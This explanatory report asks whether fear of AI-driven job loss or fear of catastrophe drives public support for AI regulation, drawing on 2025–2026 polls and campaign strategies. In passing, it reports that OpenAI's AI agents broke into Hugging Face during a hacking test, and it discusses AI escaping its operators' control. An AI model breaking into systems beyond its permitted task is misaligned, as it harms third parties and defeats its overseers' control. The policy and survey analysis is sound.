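# Fear of Job Loss and Fear of Catastrophe as Sources of Support for AI Regulation

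## The two worries and how polls measure them

In almost every US and European survey about regulating artificial intelligence (AI), people who want more regulation far outnumber those who want less. Many of them also worry about AI. The two worries that dominate the political argument are that AI will take jobs and that it could escape human control and do enormous harm. Campaigners and researchers disagree about which worry produces the support for rules, slowdowns and bans. The answer matters to groups that want AI safety laws, because they have to choose what to talk about and whom to ally with.

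In this report, job-loss anxiety means worry that AI will destroy jobs, whether one's own or other people's. Catastrophic-risk concern means worry that AI could cause mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Neither term covers the many other worries pollsters ask about, such as scams, false information and students who stop learning to write.

The same person can hold both worries. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern was lost jobs, including his own, and then brought up the killer robots of *Terminator*. Fortune ran the story as *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). He seems fairly typical. *US public attitudes towards artificial intelligence*, a report on a large repeated American survey, concluded that people worry about catastrophic and everyday harms together.

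People's worries about AI can be self-interested, meaning fear for their own job or safety, or society-wide, meaning fear for the country or humanity. With jobs, the gap between the two is wide. In March 2026, 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce job opportunities in general, while 30% feared that it would make their own job obsolete, according to GovTech's *How many Americans are worried that AI will make their jobs obsolete?* (2026). Both figures had risen since April 2025, from 56% and 21%. Travis M., in *What's scaring people about AI?*, found a similar pattern across AI harms generally, with 55% of participants highly concerned about effects on society and only 2.4% more worried for themselves than for society. Most job-loss anxiety is therefore about other people's jobs. The distinction is harder to draw for extinction, which would kill the respondent along with everyone else.

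### What it means for a worry to drive support

The question "Which worry drives support for regulation?" can mean at least four things, and the answer can depend on which one is meant.

1. **Which worry is more common?** This is a matter of counting, and ordinary polls can do it.
2. **Which worry better separates supporters from opponents?** Suppose 80% of a law's supporters fear for jobs, and so do 80% of its opponents. Job-loss anxiety is then very common and tells you nothing about who supports the law. If 40% of supporters and 10% of opponents fear extinction, the rarer worry is much the better guide.
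3. **Which worry changes opinions when somebody raises it?** People may already have priced in a fear they have held for years, so that one more reminder moves nobody.
4. **Which worry makes people act?** Mobilisation means turning an opinion into a signature, a protest or a vote. It depends heavily on salience, which is how important people think an issue is compared with other issues. Someone can fear extinction, favour a ban on the most powerful systems, and vote on the price of groceries.

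Researchers use different tools for each. To find out what separates supporters from opponents they mostly use regression, a statistical method that estimates how far one factor goes with an outcome when other measured factors are held fixed. In its simplest form, person $i$'s support for regulation $S_i$ is modelled as

$$S_i = a + b_J J_i + b_C C_i + b_X X_i + e_i$$

where $J_i$ is the person's job-loss anxiety, $C_i$ is their catastrophic-risk concern, $X_i$ stands for things like age and party, and $e_i$ is whatever the model misses. If both worries use the same scale, a larger $b_C$ than $b_J$ means that catastrophic-risk concern goes more closely with support. It doesn't mean that the concern produces the support. Distrust of technology companies, for instance, might make people both more fearful and keener on rules, and a regression that leaves distrust out will credit the fear with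 its work.

CBS News' *Poll analysis on what things AI, rather than people, should do* (2026) makes a simpler comparison of the same kind. People who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs were more likely than others to want it restricted. This comparison links job-loss anxiety to support for regulation without controlling for other factors.

Survey experiments give better evidence of what causes people's opinions. Researchers randomly give people different texts and then ask everyone the same questions, so any difference in answers beyond what chance would produce must come from the texts. In an early example, described in GovAI's *Appendix C*, respondents saw "AI", "automation", "machine learning" or "robotics" at random and said which applications used it. But these experiments usually measure what people think a minute after reading a paragraph, which may differ from what they think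 a month later.

A conjoint experiment is a survey in which people choose between options whose features vary at random. A researcher might show people two imaginary AI laws that differ in what they prohibit, who enforces them and how much they cost, ask which they prefer, and repeat this with new pairs. After thousands of choices, the researcher can measure how much a feature matters by how much more often, on average, people choose laws that include it.

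None of these tools measures action directly, which would require counting petitions, donations or votes. Most studies instead ask people what they would be willing to do, which is a weak substitute for measuring what they actually do.

### Opinion in autumn 2026

Three American polls from the autumn of 2026 show most clearly how common the two worries are. The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC interviewed 2,140 adults on 24–28 September, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Labow (2026) summarised the results in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. Quinnipiac University Poll asked more directly about extinction in *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September. Navigator Research repeated questions from the previous December in *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released three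 weeks later. The wording of the questions matters a great deal, so the table stays close to the pollsters' own.

| Poll | What people were answering | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, in Fortune | Is AI development "too fast", "about right" or "too slow"? | 64%, 27%, 8% |
| AP-NORC, in Fortune | How important is it that the US government keep AI under human control? | About 8 in 10 "extremely" or "very" |
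| AP-NORC, in Fortune | How important is it that the government protect US workers? | About 8 in 10 "extremely" or "very" |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Concern that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" | 38% very, 35% somewhat |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Requiring AI developers to meet independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development" | 86% support, 9% oppose |
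| Quinnipiac University Poll | What should US AI companies do about the pace of development? | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |
| Navigator Research | More or less regulation of AI? | 66% more, 12% less |

In the AP-NORC poll, about equal shares of respondents gave high ratings to protecting workers and to human control of AI. This doesn't establish that the two worries matter equally, because respondents rated each priority separately and didn't have to give up one to get the other. They did distinguish between some priorities. Only about half gave the same high rating to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China. But the poll doesn't show which priority people who rated both workers and human control highly would pick if they had to choose.

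Quinnipiac's 73% combines respondents who were very concerned with those who were somewhat concerned, and the question was about something that "could potentially" happen. The figure therefore includes people who are mildly troubled by what they see as a remote possibility of extinction. The 38% who were very concerned are a better measure of serious fear, and they are still a large share of American adults. Quinnipiac also asked which was more worrying, people using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing so, and 52% chose people while 33% chose AI agents. Some of the fear that appears in answers to questions about survival may therefore be fear of people misusing AI, which is a different problem from loss of control and might call for different rules.

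Other pollsters found much the same that month. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reported a Politico poll in which most Americans believed the warnings that AI could destroy humanity. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most respondents worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but they wanted to slow AI development rather than stop it. That fits Quinnipiac's results, where the largest group wanted a slowdown and fewer than a third wanted companies to stop until someone could evaluate the systems' safety.

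Support this lopsided is hard to explain because there are so few opponents to compare with the supporters. Independent safety standards, for example, are favoured by 86% and opposed by only 9%. The same problem applies to Quinnipiac's finding that 91% think it important for the country to establish guardrails for AI. Proposals that split the public, such as stopping development, are more useful for finding out which worry matters more.

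Navigator did make people choose. It asked for the two aspects of AI that concerned them most, and 44% picked safety and security, 35% the economy and 35% society. I would not put much weight on the nine-point gap between safety and the economy as evidence that people fear catastrophe more than job loss, because both options combined several worries. "Safety and security" covered cyberattacks, scams, dangerous weapons and AI threatening humanity, while "economy" covered job losses, a stock market bubble and a possible crash. Someone worried only about scams could choose the first option without thinking about extinction.

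The polls differ most on salience. When Navigator asked people to select five issues for the president and Congress to focus on, 21% included AI in October 2026, up from 7% in December 2025. AI was level with crime and taxes but far behind inflation (61%), jobs and the economy (44%) and healthcare (41%). *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reported a September poll of 1,502 registered voters in which AI came last of 13 issues, even though half of the voters thought it was moving too fast. Public First, a British research firm, asked a broader question about what would concern people most over the next five years. Just over a third of the more than 18,000 respondents in 15 countries put AI development among their top concerns, ahead of immigration, according to Zhang and Johnson, in *AI becomes a top global concern*. These results are compatible, since many people think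 AI will be a big problem by 2031 but still want Congress to deal with prices first.

### The picture in 2025

A year earlier, AI looked like a much smaller issue. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that campaigns for responsible AI, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reported that the public ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. A commenter on *Survey reveals chasm between public and expert views of AI*, a forum post about the results, said that respondents rated every other listed problem as more serious, so AI may have ranked last.

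Despite AI's low salience, many people expressed worry when interviewers asked about particular harms. Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) found that 60% were concerned about AI replacing human relationships and 57% about AI leading to mass unemployment. People who wanted more regulation outnumbered those satisfied with current rules by three to one.

Trippenbach and colleagues cite the Seismic survey, among other research, as evidence that the public considers catastrophic AI risks unlikely. Their often-repeated finding that existential risk came last is from a separate test of campaign messages in October 2025, in which 1,063 Americans were asked what would make them act, not what they feared. The same paper reports that around 60% of people in various polls worry about loss of control, about the same share as worry about jobs, so whatever advantage jobs had in 2025 did not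 come from many more people worrying about them.

Trippenbach and colleagues' paper does not contain the reported fall in concern about loss of control from 67% to 36%. It describes the concern as holding steady, and cites a British government survey from 2023 alongside Seismic's own. Two percentages show a trend only if pollsters asked similar samples the same question with the same answer options, and there is no sign that these two figures came from such polls. The claim should be dropped unless someone produces the questions.

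A gap of that size could appear without anyone changing their mind. On a single question in Quinnipiac's poll, 73% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned about human survival, but the figure falls to 38% if the somewhat concerned are left out. Changing the question format can shift the results even more. In June 2025 Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 5,023 American adults, and those who rated AI's risks to society as high explained why in their own words. Only 17% of them mentioned loss of human control, and 9% mentioned job loss, according to the summary by New Space Economy (2025). The most common theme, at 27%, was the erosion of human abilities and connections.

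The Pew answers don't strongly support either side of the dispute. Among the people most worried about AI, fewer than one in five mentioned control unprompted, and fewer than one in ten mentioned jobs. Control was the more common answer, but "loss of control" in an open answer could mean anything from a rogue superintelligence to a customer service line with no human on it. Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025) sorted people's reasons for thinking AI unsafe and listed false output, malicious use and lack of control before job displacement.

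Older figures differ for similar reasons. The literature review *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) reports that 53% of people worldwide expected AI to destroy more jobs than it created, in research from 2021, while 12% of Americans feared catastrophic outcomes from advanced AI in an earlier survey. That 12% is not directly comparable to Quinnipiac's 73%, because expecting a catastrophe is different from being somewhat concerned about a potential one. Some of the sixfold difference probably reflects a real rise in fear, but the two figures don't show how much of it comes from the wording.

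### What happened in between, and what it can explain

Two events between the Seismic survey and the autumn polls might have raised concern about catastrophic risk. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. The second event was a series of warnings from people in the AI industry in September. A resignation post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, publicly backed him and put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. Leaders of AI companies called for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, according to Fortune's story, and President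 Trump opposed one, citing competition with China.

Earlier polls show that most of the demand for regulation existed before these events. In autumn 2025, nearly three-quarters of American adults supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until it was proven safe, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for such policies. In May 2026, two months before the break-in, 71% of Americans told YouGov that AI was developing too quickly (TechRadar, *New study finds most Americans think the pace of AI development is*). AP-NORC's figure in September was lower, at 64%. Because the pollsters and questions differ, this doesn't show that the break-in reassured people, but there is no sign of a large increase in that opinion either.

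Trends from the same pollster are better evidence, and they are mixed. Quinnipiac found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives in September 2026, little changed since March. The share saying the government was not doing enough to regulate AI had risen earlier, from 69% in April 2025 to 74% in March 2026 (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). In Navigator's polls, the share wanting more regulation rose six points between December 2025 and October 2026, but two readings ten months apart can't show whether the increase came before or after July.

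Salience is the only measure whose timing suggests that either event may have had an effect. The share putting AI among their top five issues rose four points in eight months, from 7% in December to 11% in August, then ten points in the next two, to 16% in September and 21% in October. The August reading came after the break-in but before the faster rise, so if either event mattered, it was more likely the September warnings.

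Even there, other things were happening at the same time. The midterm elections were weeks away, and data centres had become an issue in major races. Job-loss anxiety had also been climbing, and the 14-point rise in the share of Americans expecting fewer jobs was complete by March, before any of the agent break-ins. Everyone in the country experienced the same events that September, so there is no comparison group of people who missed the news. Interviewing the same people before and after would help, particularly if the pollster also recorded who had heard about the warnings. However, people who follow AI news closely probably differ from those who don't in other ways.

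## The case for building support on jobs

Many Americans who want more regulation of AI don't rank it among their top priorities for Washington. Campaigners who want to lead with jobs think voters already agree with AI safety advocates but don't yet care enough to punish politicians who ignore the issue. They believe everyday harms such as job loss can make voters care enough.

### Two reasons to lead with jobs

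John Sherman, president of the AI Risk Network, worries mainly about extinction. He spent decades in television and video production before he came across a 2023 *TIME* article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects advanced AI to kill everyone. "I think we have to take side roads to get to the destination," he said in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. The side roads are whatever already bothers people, such as a new AI policy at work, a data centre behind the school or a teenager's conversations with ChatGPT. Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work at the Seismic Foundation, similarly want campaigns to begin with jobs and children, and the resulting rules to reduce catastrophic risk as well.

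Other people would campaign on jobs and corporate power even if AI could never escape human control. Alex McCoy ran the left-wing coalition of Humans First, an advocacy group, and then helped found its successor, Irreplaceable. McCoy's website, *Alexander McCoy*, lists hiring and firing by algorithm, surveillance at work, data centres and the tech industry's political spending as the focus of McCoy's work. In the Transformer article, McCoy calls harms like these symptoms and says the disease is a group of unaccountable billionaire investors and executives.

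Union leaders talk in similar terms. In April 2026 the heads of many of the largest American unions joined Senator Bernie Sanders to attack "AI oligarchs" and demand that workers steer the introduction of AI, according to Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* (2026). Futurism's *Injury to One* reported that they also renewed Sanders's call for a pause in AI development until safety nets exist for displaced workers. Campaigners worried about human extinction also want a pause, but a different one, because a generous enough safety net would satisfy the unions' condition even if no one had learned to control the systems.

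Sacchi and Buzzelli (2026), in *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety*, make the scholarly case for this approach. They accept that the risks of losing control are profound, but call the safety agenda of the leading AI companies comparatively narrow. AI that stays fully under control can still move income from workers to owners and put skilled people out of work. In their survey of 24,493 people in 11 countries, majorities everywhere wanted an independent authority to regulate generative AI, from about 60% in Italy and South Korea to over 80% in Britain. It is unclear from that result which worry lay behind the answers. But demand for strict rules on workplace AI fell sharply when the scenario included new jobs as well as job losses, so respondents did care about who gains and who loses.

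Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty (2025), in *Position*, also argue that AI safety researchers concentrate on harmful content, manipulation and existential risk and neglect AI's effects on work. *Position* cites a finding that writing and coding job posts fell 21% after ChatGPT was released, and that image-creation posts fell 17% after image generators were. Those figures come from online labour markets, where clients can quickly replace freelancers with software, so they may not apply to ordinary employment.

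The two groups can campaign together for a long time without their motives mattering, but *Automation and Its Discontents*, by the philosophers Sterri and Skjelbred, shows where their aims could conflict. The paper takes avoiding extinction as the goal and argues that mass job loss could rouse labour movements worldwide to win a lasting ban on advanced AI research. The job losses would have to be sudden. If they were gradual, governments could calm people with small concessions, and workers might blame themselves for failing to retrain. Sterri and Skjelbred therefore suggest that, in the short run, people who want a ban might support faster automation and oppose policies that soften its impact, such as labour protections or a basic income.

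Unions exist to win those protections. Sterri and Skjelbred concede that the plan is ethically dubious, that the unrest might bring authoritarians to power, and that nobody could organise workers against automation after visibly speeding it up. They suggest that some people speed up automation while others build the coalition, and leave open whether this could stay secret. Neither Sherman nor Trippenbach and colleagues propose anything like this. But a union leader who read Sterri and Skjelbred's paper would have good reason to ask new allies from the AI safety world what they really want.

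### From worry about jobs to rules on AI

The political argument begins with research, cited by Trippenbach and colleagues, which finds that officials and lobbyists settle an issue among themselves when voters agree about it but don't much care. Trippenbach and colleagues expect the result to favour the industry in the United States. Leading the Future, a network of pro-AI campaign funds, had reported raising more than $75 million by the spring of 2026 and claimed to have raised $140 million. Against that much money, a large majority may achieve very little if the issue never affects how they vote.

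Making an issue salient can change this. Trippenbach and colleagues cite the civil rights movement, climate policy and gun rights, along with a count of nearly 300 American interest groups that historians credit with a measurable policy result since 1945. These examples show that salience can work, but they give little indication of how often, because they leave out campaigns that drew wide attention and changed no law.

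The threat of job loss should make AI more salient than the threat of extinction does, partly because of the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Most people can picture a laid-off colleague, but their example of a takeover by superintelligent AI is *Terminator*, which may make the danger seem like fiction. As further evidence, Trippenbach and colleagues report that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the famous expert warnings of 2023, and that searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides linked to chatbots.

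This evidence favours campaigns about children more than campaigns about jobs. The paper's focus groups also found a problem specific to jobs. People cared deeply about them but rarely connected the risk to their own job with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Sterri and Skjelbred expect this self-blame from gradual displacement, and it appeared before any mass unemployment. A jobs campaign could still work, since jobs messages came first in Seismic's own message test, but picking a message in a survey is much easier than joining a campaign.

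Worried people also need organisations to join. Transformer estimated that between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people attended a protest by the group Stop the AI Race outside Anthropic's office in March 2026. Unions already have members, staff and money. McCoy argues that AI safety will never match the industry's money and influence without such allies, and that the people AI is hurting now will fight hardest. He expects Congress to legislate on AI one way or another, and organised groups to shape what it passes. Sherman adds that customers, workers and investors could make unsafe AI "bad for business".

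Some of these allies have already signed the same text. The endorsers of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) include the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, along with safety groups such as the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and PauseAI. Ekō's *Stop the Race to Replace Humans* (2026), a petition for the declaration, combines billionaires' greed, energy bills and "runaway AI" in one appeal. But signing takes little effort, and it would mean more if a teachers' union spent money supporting a law about testing AI models for dangerous abilities.

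Allies also have their own aims. McCoy has spoken of making "weird bedfellows" in the fight against big AI companies. Spitfire News criticised a Humans First organiser for praising the AI plan of Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican who has strongly hinted that her children's online safety bill was meant to limit what children read about LGBTQ people. Adding such partners may lead others to leave the coalition.

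Campaigners worried about extinction most need the last step, which Trippenbach and colleagues call spillover. Rules that politicians pass because of one harm end up covering others. Outrage over chatbot suicides, for example, could lead to safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. A regulator with the staff and powers to test whether a chatbot endangers teenagers could later test whether a model can escape its operators. Trippenbach and colleagues compare this with environmental policy, where separate fights over air quality, biodiversity and energy security merged into one agenda. They offer the comparison as a guide to thinking, not a forecast, and warn that campaigns could stall at age limits for chatbots.

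The step looks harder for jobs than for suicides. People who fear layoffs will naturally ask for retraining, income support or limits on replacing staff, and a government can grant all of these without testing any AI models. Campaigners would have to deliberately add safety rules to these demands. One exception is a slowdown or pause, which would both protect jobs and give safety researchers more time.

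### Three barriers to fear of extinction

Trippenbach and colleagues also argue that three features of human psychology make extinction warnings less effective. They suggest that much of the population may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with the message. They acknowledge that they are inferring this from research in other fields and have no direct experimental evidence that the mechanisms operate for AI.

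**Avoiding thoughts of death.** Terror management theory holds that reminders of death make people anxious, and that they respond by defending their self-esteem and worldview. A message like "everyone dies" might therefore catch people's attention but lead them to dismiss it. The evidence for the theory is weaker than the paper suggests, since Many Labs 4, a large replication project, failed to reproduce its classic effect. Much of the other evidence concerns one's own death, as in conversations about cancer care, and the death of everyone may feel different. Even if the theory is right, it is unclear what it predicts for AI. Many people already distrust AI companies, and defending that view might make them more supportive of regulation.

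The paper's own examples also count against this barrier. Stories about a child's suicide remind people of death, yet these are the stories that sent people searching for AI regulation. *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, is full of death, and Trippenbach and colleagues list it among the films that mobilised the public. They explain in a footnote that viewers knew of Hiroshima and many had lived through the Second World War. That would explain why nuclear war felt real to them, but not why so much death didn't put them off.

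**Poor intuition for exponential growth.** Experiments since the 1970s have firmly established that people badly underestimate anything that grows by a constant percentage, including educated people who know about the bias. Scenarios in which AI systems build better AI systems, ever faster, may feel unrealistic because they depend on this sort of growth. But the bias gives no reason to focus on jobs instead, because someone who underestimates how fast AI is improving will also underestimate how soon it could do their work. Most Americans also already tell pollsters that AI is developing too fast, which they can believe without calculating a growth curve.

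**Lack of personal reference.** People remember information better when they have related it to themselves (the self-reference effect). Almost everyone has had a job or looked for one, but nobody has lived through an AI takeover. Of the three barriers, this one gives the clearest reason to talk about jobs. But the cited research is mainly about memory, and people who remember a message may still not write to a member of Congress about it. Most job-loss anxiety is also about other people's jobs, so it is not personal enough to fully support the argument.

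One group in Seismic's survey fits poorly with this third barrier. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend two groups as the easiest to mobilise. The "Tech-Positive Urbanites", about 20 million people across the five countries, fit the theory well because they worry about their own jobs and often join protests. The "World Guardians", about 31 million, feel that their jobs are fairly safe and worry about society and future generations. Concern for other people seems to be enough to motivate them, since they vote, sign petitions and are the group most likely to say there is too little regulation of AI, at 60%.

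Another, simpler explanation for why no mass movement against extinction had appeared by 2025 is that AI safety advocates had hardly tried to build one. According to Transformer, they spent years working through researchers, executives and policymakers and deliberately kept the public out. *AI populism's warning shots* (2026) describes safety researchers in early 2025 dismissing questions about jobs as concerns about short-term harms. If the September 2026 warnings did help to raise AI's salience, the public can engage with the risk of extinction.

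### The claim of a shared cause

If job loss and loss of control had the same cause, campaigning on jobs, Sherman's side road, would also help address loss of control. The claim that they do has two quite different versions.

McCoy argues that the same executives have the power to replace workers and to race ahead with AI systems they don't fully understand, and that nobody can stop them from doing either. In McCoy's view, making them answerable to the public would help with both problems.

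In the other version, job loss itself can lead to catastrophe. At a 2023 Senate hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal suggested that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, might have had jobs in mind when he called superhuman AI a threat to humanity's existence. People on Twitter mocked Blumenthal. In *Maybe job displacement is an extreme risk*, jesswhittles draws on *Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, to argue that the two threats may be closer than they sound. In this argument, AI becomes better than people at most mental work, and employers need less human labour overall, whereas earlier machines mostly moved people into different jobs. As people matter less to the economy, they lose influence over it, and AI systems control more of its resources and decisions. Even if no AI rebels, the economy may eventually stop maintaining the infrastructure and supply chains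 that people need to live.

If that is the danger, a basic income is only a partial answer, because it gives people money but not power. jesswhittles suggests asking which jobs, perhaps in politics or infrastructure, people should keep so that humanity stays in charge. A union would probably choose different jobs, since its members need theirs whether or not the work gives them power. Still, the idea has reached the labour press, where *Is AI's brave new world unsafe for workers and humanity?* in People's World quotes the researcher David Krueger on the "gradual disempowerment" of workers.

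A reader of the Transformer article objected that loss of control is not an extension of job displacement, because it means an AI acting against its overseers. The objection is right about sudden loss of control. OpenAI's agents did not need anyone to lose a job before they could break into Hugging Face. The disempowerment argument covers only gradual loss of control. McCoy's version could cover both kinds if competition makes companies careless, but a careful, publicly owned laboratory might also build a system it couldn't control. *The left should start taking AI capabilities seriously*, an essay for left-wing organisers, acknowledges that AI could go wrong either because governments fail to stop the race or because of a technical failure. It also argues that distrust of corporations is reason enough to slow the most advanced AI, so an alliance with a shared demand may not need a shared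 cause.

The word "control" can hide the difference between regulating AI at work and preventing a catastrophe. Esther Lynch, who leads the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), calls for respect for "the human in control principle" in ETUC's *EU poll shows huge support for AI at work directive*. In a statement about workplace law, that presumably means that a person rather than a program should decide whom to hire or dismiss. An employer could follow this principle even if an AI company lost control of its newest model.

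Several premises of the shared-cause claim are empirical, and researchers could test them:

- **AI will reduce the total need for human work.** If so, labour's share of national income should fall and AI's share of output should rise. *Gradual Disempowerment* proposes tracking AI's share of GDP for this reason.
- **People who lose their economic role lose political influence.** Researchers could compare countries that live off workers' taxes with countries that live off oil, though these differ in many other ways.
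- **The same commercial pressure drives layoffs and careless development.** Companies under more pressure to sell automation should then have worse safety records, and holding executives liable should improve both.
- **Voters will make the connection.** A survey experiment could give some people the disempowerment argument and check whether their support rises for safety testing, or only for help for workers.

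A further premise, that people couldn't keep overall control of a mostly automated economy, is much harder to test before such an economy exists. No survey will settle whether a few executives should hold so much power, because that is a moral question. McCoy and the unions could lose all of these empirical arguments and still have their reasons to campaign on jobs, but Sherman would have to show that the campaign makes extinction less likely.

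## Two cases against building support on jobs

Some critics of Sherman's side roads want to tell people plainly that AI may kill everyone, and to keep jobs in the background. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment who writes about the politics of AI, has a different objection. He expects concern about jobs to crowd out every other argument about AI, and he doesn't want AI safety advocates to build a mass movement around any fear, including fear of extinction.

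### Naming extinction first

An organiser at PauseAI Global, which campaigns for an international halt to building more powerful AI, has tried to win support through concerns other than extinction. The organiser at first expected that people who backed a pause for any reason would eventually come to worry about extinction, much as people who go vegan for the environment often end up caring about the animals. After thinking it over for about a year, the organiser gave up on the idea.

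Recruiting people on other grounds had proved hard. The people running Artists Against Generative AI, a Facebook group with 80,000 members, agreed to share PauseAI's material, but it brought in nobody. A few media campaigns about copyright got little attention. The organiser isn't sure why, but came to think that success would also have been a problem, because a group that grows by promising to protect artists has to keep working on copyright, which was the wrong direction for PauseAI.

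This is one person's account of a few attempts, and sharing a post is a weak way to recruit anyone. Artists do turn out for other events. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reports that picture-book authors and illustrators who said AI was replacing them joined a coalition protest in London, and that one had spent six hours making a flag. But they came because of their own work. Sherman's plan depends on artists who join over copyright later starting to worry about extinction, and neither story shows whether they do.

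The organiser still uses the news. When PauseAI protested against Google DeepMind for breaking commitments it had made at an AI summit in Seoul, the protesters used signs, speeches and even a comic skit to present extinction as a major reason to care. The organiser doubts that those commitments will decide whether humanity survives, but the breach was recent and hard to dispute. Protesters could use a round of layoffs in the same way, provided the speakers went on to say what they were really afraid of.

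Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky, makes the general case for bluntness in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has worked on the dangers of advanced AI for over two decades. He thinks people who fear extinction but talk about something milder weaken their own case. In his view, a speaker who seems embarrassed by the belief teaches listeners to treat it as shameful. Listeners also notice when the remedy doesn't fit the alarm, and an annual safety report is a strangely small thing to ask of companies if you believe everyone is going to die. Politicians who never hear the real reason for a proposal come up with their own explanation, as J.D. Vance did when he warned that regulation would entrench the established tech companies.

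Soares was criticising people in Washington who talk about bioweapons when they mean superintelligence. This criticism doesn't apply to McCoy, who campaigns on a sincere concern, and only partly applies to Sherman, who says openly that jobs are an indirect route. It applies strongly to Sterri and Skjelbred's plan to speed up automation, because that plan might depend on secrecy.

The evidence for bluntness comes mostly from private conversations. At a dinner with an elected official, Soares urged the other guests to speak their minds, and the boldest claim anyone made was that future AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence wiping everyone out was a much bigger worry and could start in as little as three years. Soares and Yudkowsky also asked roughly seven national security professionals to endorse their book. Five praised it strongly, one gave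 a qualified statement and one didn't have time.

But most elected officials declined to comment on the book, and when Soares wrote, none of the members of Congress who had praised it in private would do so in public. That suggests officials can believe in the danger and still think it unsafe to campaign on. A critic of the essay offered a simpler explanation for the warm reception: AI had improved, and people in Washington had noticed. Soares answered that congressional staff had been receptive since the summer of 2023, but AI was improving quickly then too, so his answer does little to rule out the critic's explanation. A retired general's opinion of the book is also a poor guide to what ordinary voters will think of it.

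Campaigners can be blunt and still have allies. Soares suggests telling a senator what you believe and then working together where your interests overlap. Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, thinks most people are fine with a campaigner who worries mainly about extinction, says so, and wants a coalition with artists who have lost work. This is harder for anyone who thinks the artists are wrong. *Slightly against aligning with neo-luddites*, an essay from the time of the first mass protest against AI art, expresses sympathy for artists who will lose income but argues that nearly free, personalised entertainment would be enormously valuable. Someone who holds this view can't honestly campaign to restrict AI art, however useful the artists would be as allies.

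### ControlAI's test of the plain message

ControlAI, a British non-profit that wants to prevent the development of superintelligence, has warned legislators plainly about the risk of extinction. It reports that it briefed more than 100 lawmakers on this risk, won the support of more than 60 British parliamentarians, and wrote an AI bill that it presented to the prime minister's office.

ControlAI had previously campaigned about an everyday harm, which allows a comparison. In 2024, alongside organisations mostly from outside the AI risk field, it called for a ban on deepfakes, which are realistic fake images and recordings, and 64 British legislators endorsed its position. On these figures, the extinction campaign won about as much support as the deepfake campaign, as Soares would predict. The comparison is rough, because ControlAI doesn't give the number of legislators it approached each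 time, and the first campaign may have made it easier to reach legislators for the second.

To reach the public, ControlAI relies on people who already have an audience. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, ControlAI's own YouTube channel drew just over 8,000 views across 2025 and early 2026, while one paid collaboration drew 1.6 million and a sponsored episode of the science show SciShow drew 1.8 million. Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, describes the problem as a "massive awareness gap".

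Views don't show that anyone changed their mind. Hank Green, the host who made the sponsored post, told the newspaper he leans towards thinking it silly to believe AI would kill us. ControlAI counts over 150 million views of its content and 140,000 signatures on its open statement, or roughly one signature per thousand views. This ratio is crude, because some viewers watched more than one video and some signatories probably watched none, but it suggests that getting people to watch is much easier than getting them to act.

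The creators' campaign, too, covers more than extinction. One fellowship for video makers in Berkeley required 60% of their output to deal with AI's effects on society, which could include workplace automation. Janet Oganah, one of the fellows, makes videos mainly about work and jobs. Her audience is about 70% women, with many viewers from the African diaspora, and she thinks they might not otherwise hear from AI safety people. Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic engineer who spoke at the same event, has had more success with strangers in bars by telling them "I think we might all die." Each may have chosen the right message for their own audience.

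### Why jobs might crowd out everything else

Leicht doesn't share this confidence that the public will care about extinction. Leicht wrote *AI Policy & Labor Politics* in early 2025, just after AI companies had released their first agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision). The paper gives three reasons to expect concern about jobs to dominate the politics of AI.

People can see job losses. Newspapers cover unemployment closely, and because AI could affect many kinds of work at once, most people might come to know somebody it had replaced. People's own security and their view of the economy also affect how they vote. Almost every large party has experience promising to protect jobs and has policies to match, from oversight requirements that slow the adoption of AI to bans on using it for certain tasks.

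Leicht worries that the issue of jobs will take up most of the limited number of headlines, press conference questions and new bills. He saw an early example in the White House launch of Stargate, a $500 billion plan for AI data centres. Executives promised to transform science and productivity, but journalists kept asking about unemployment.

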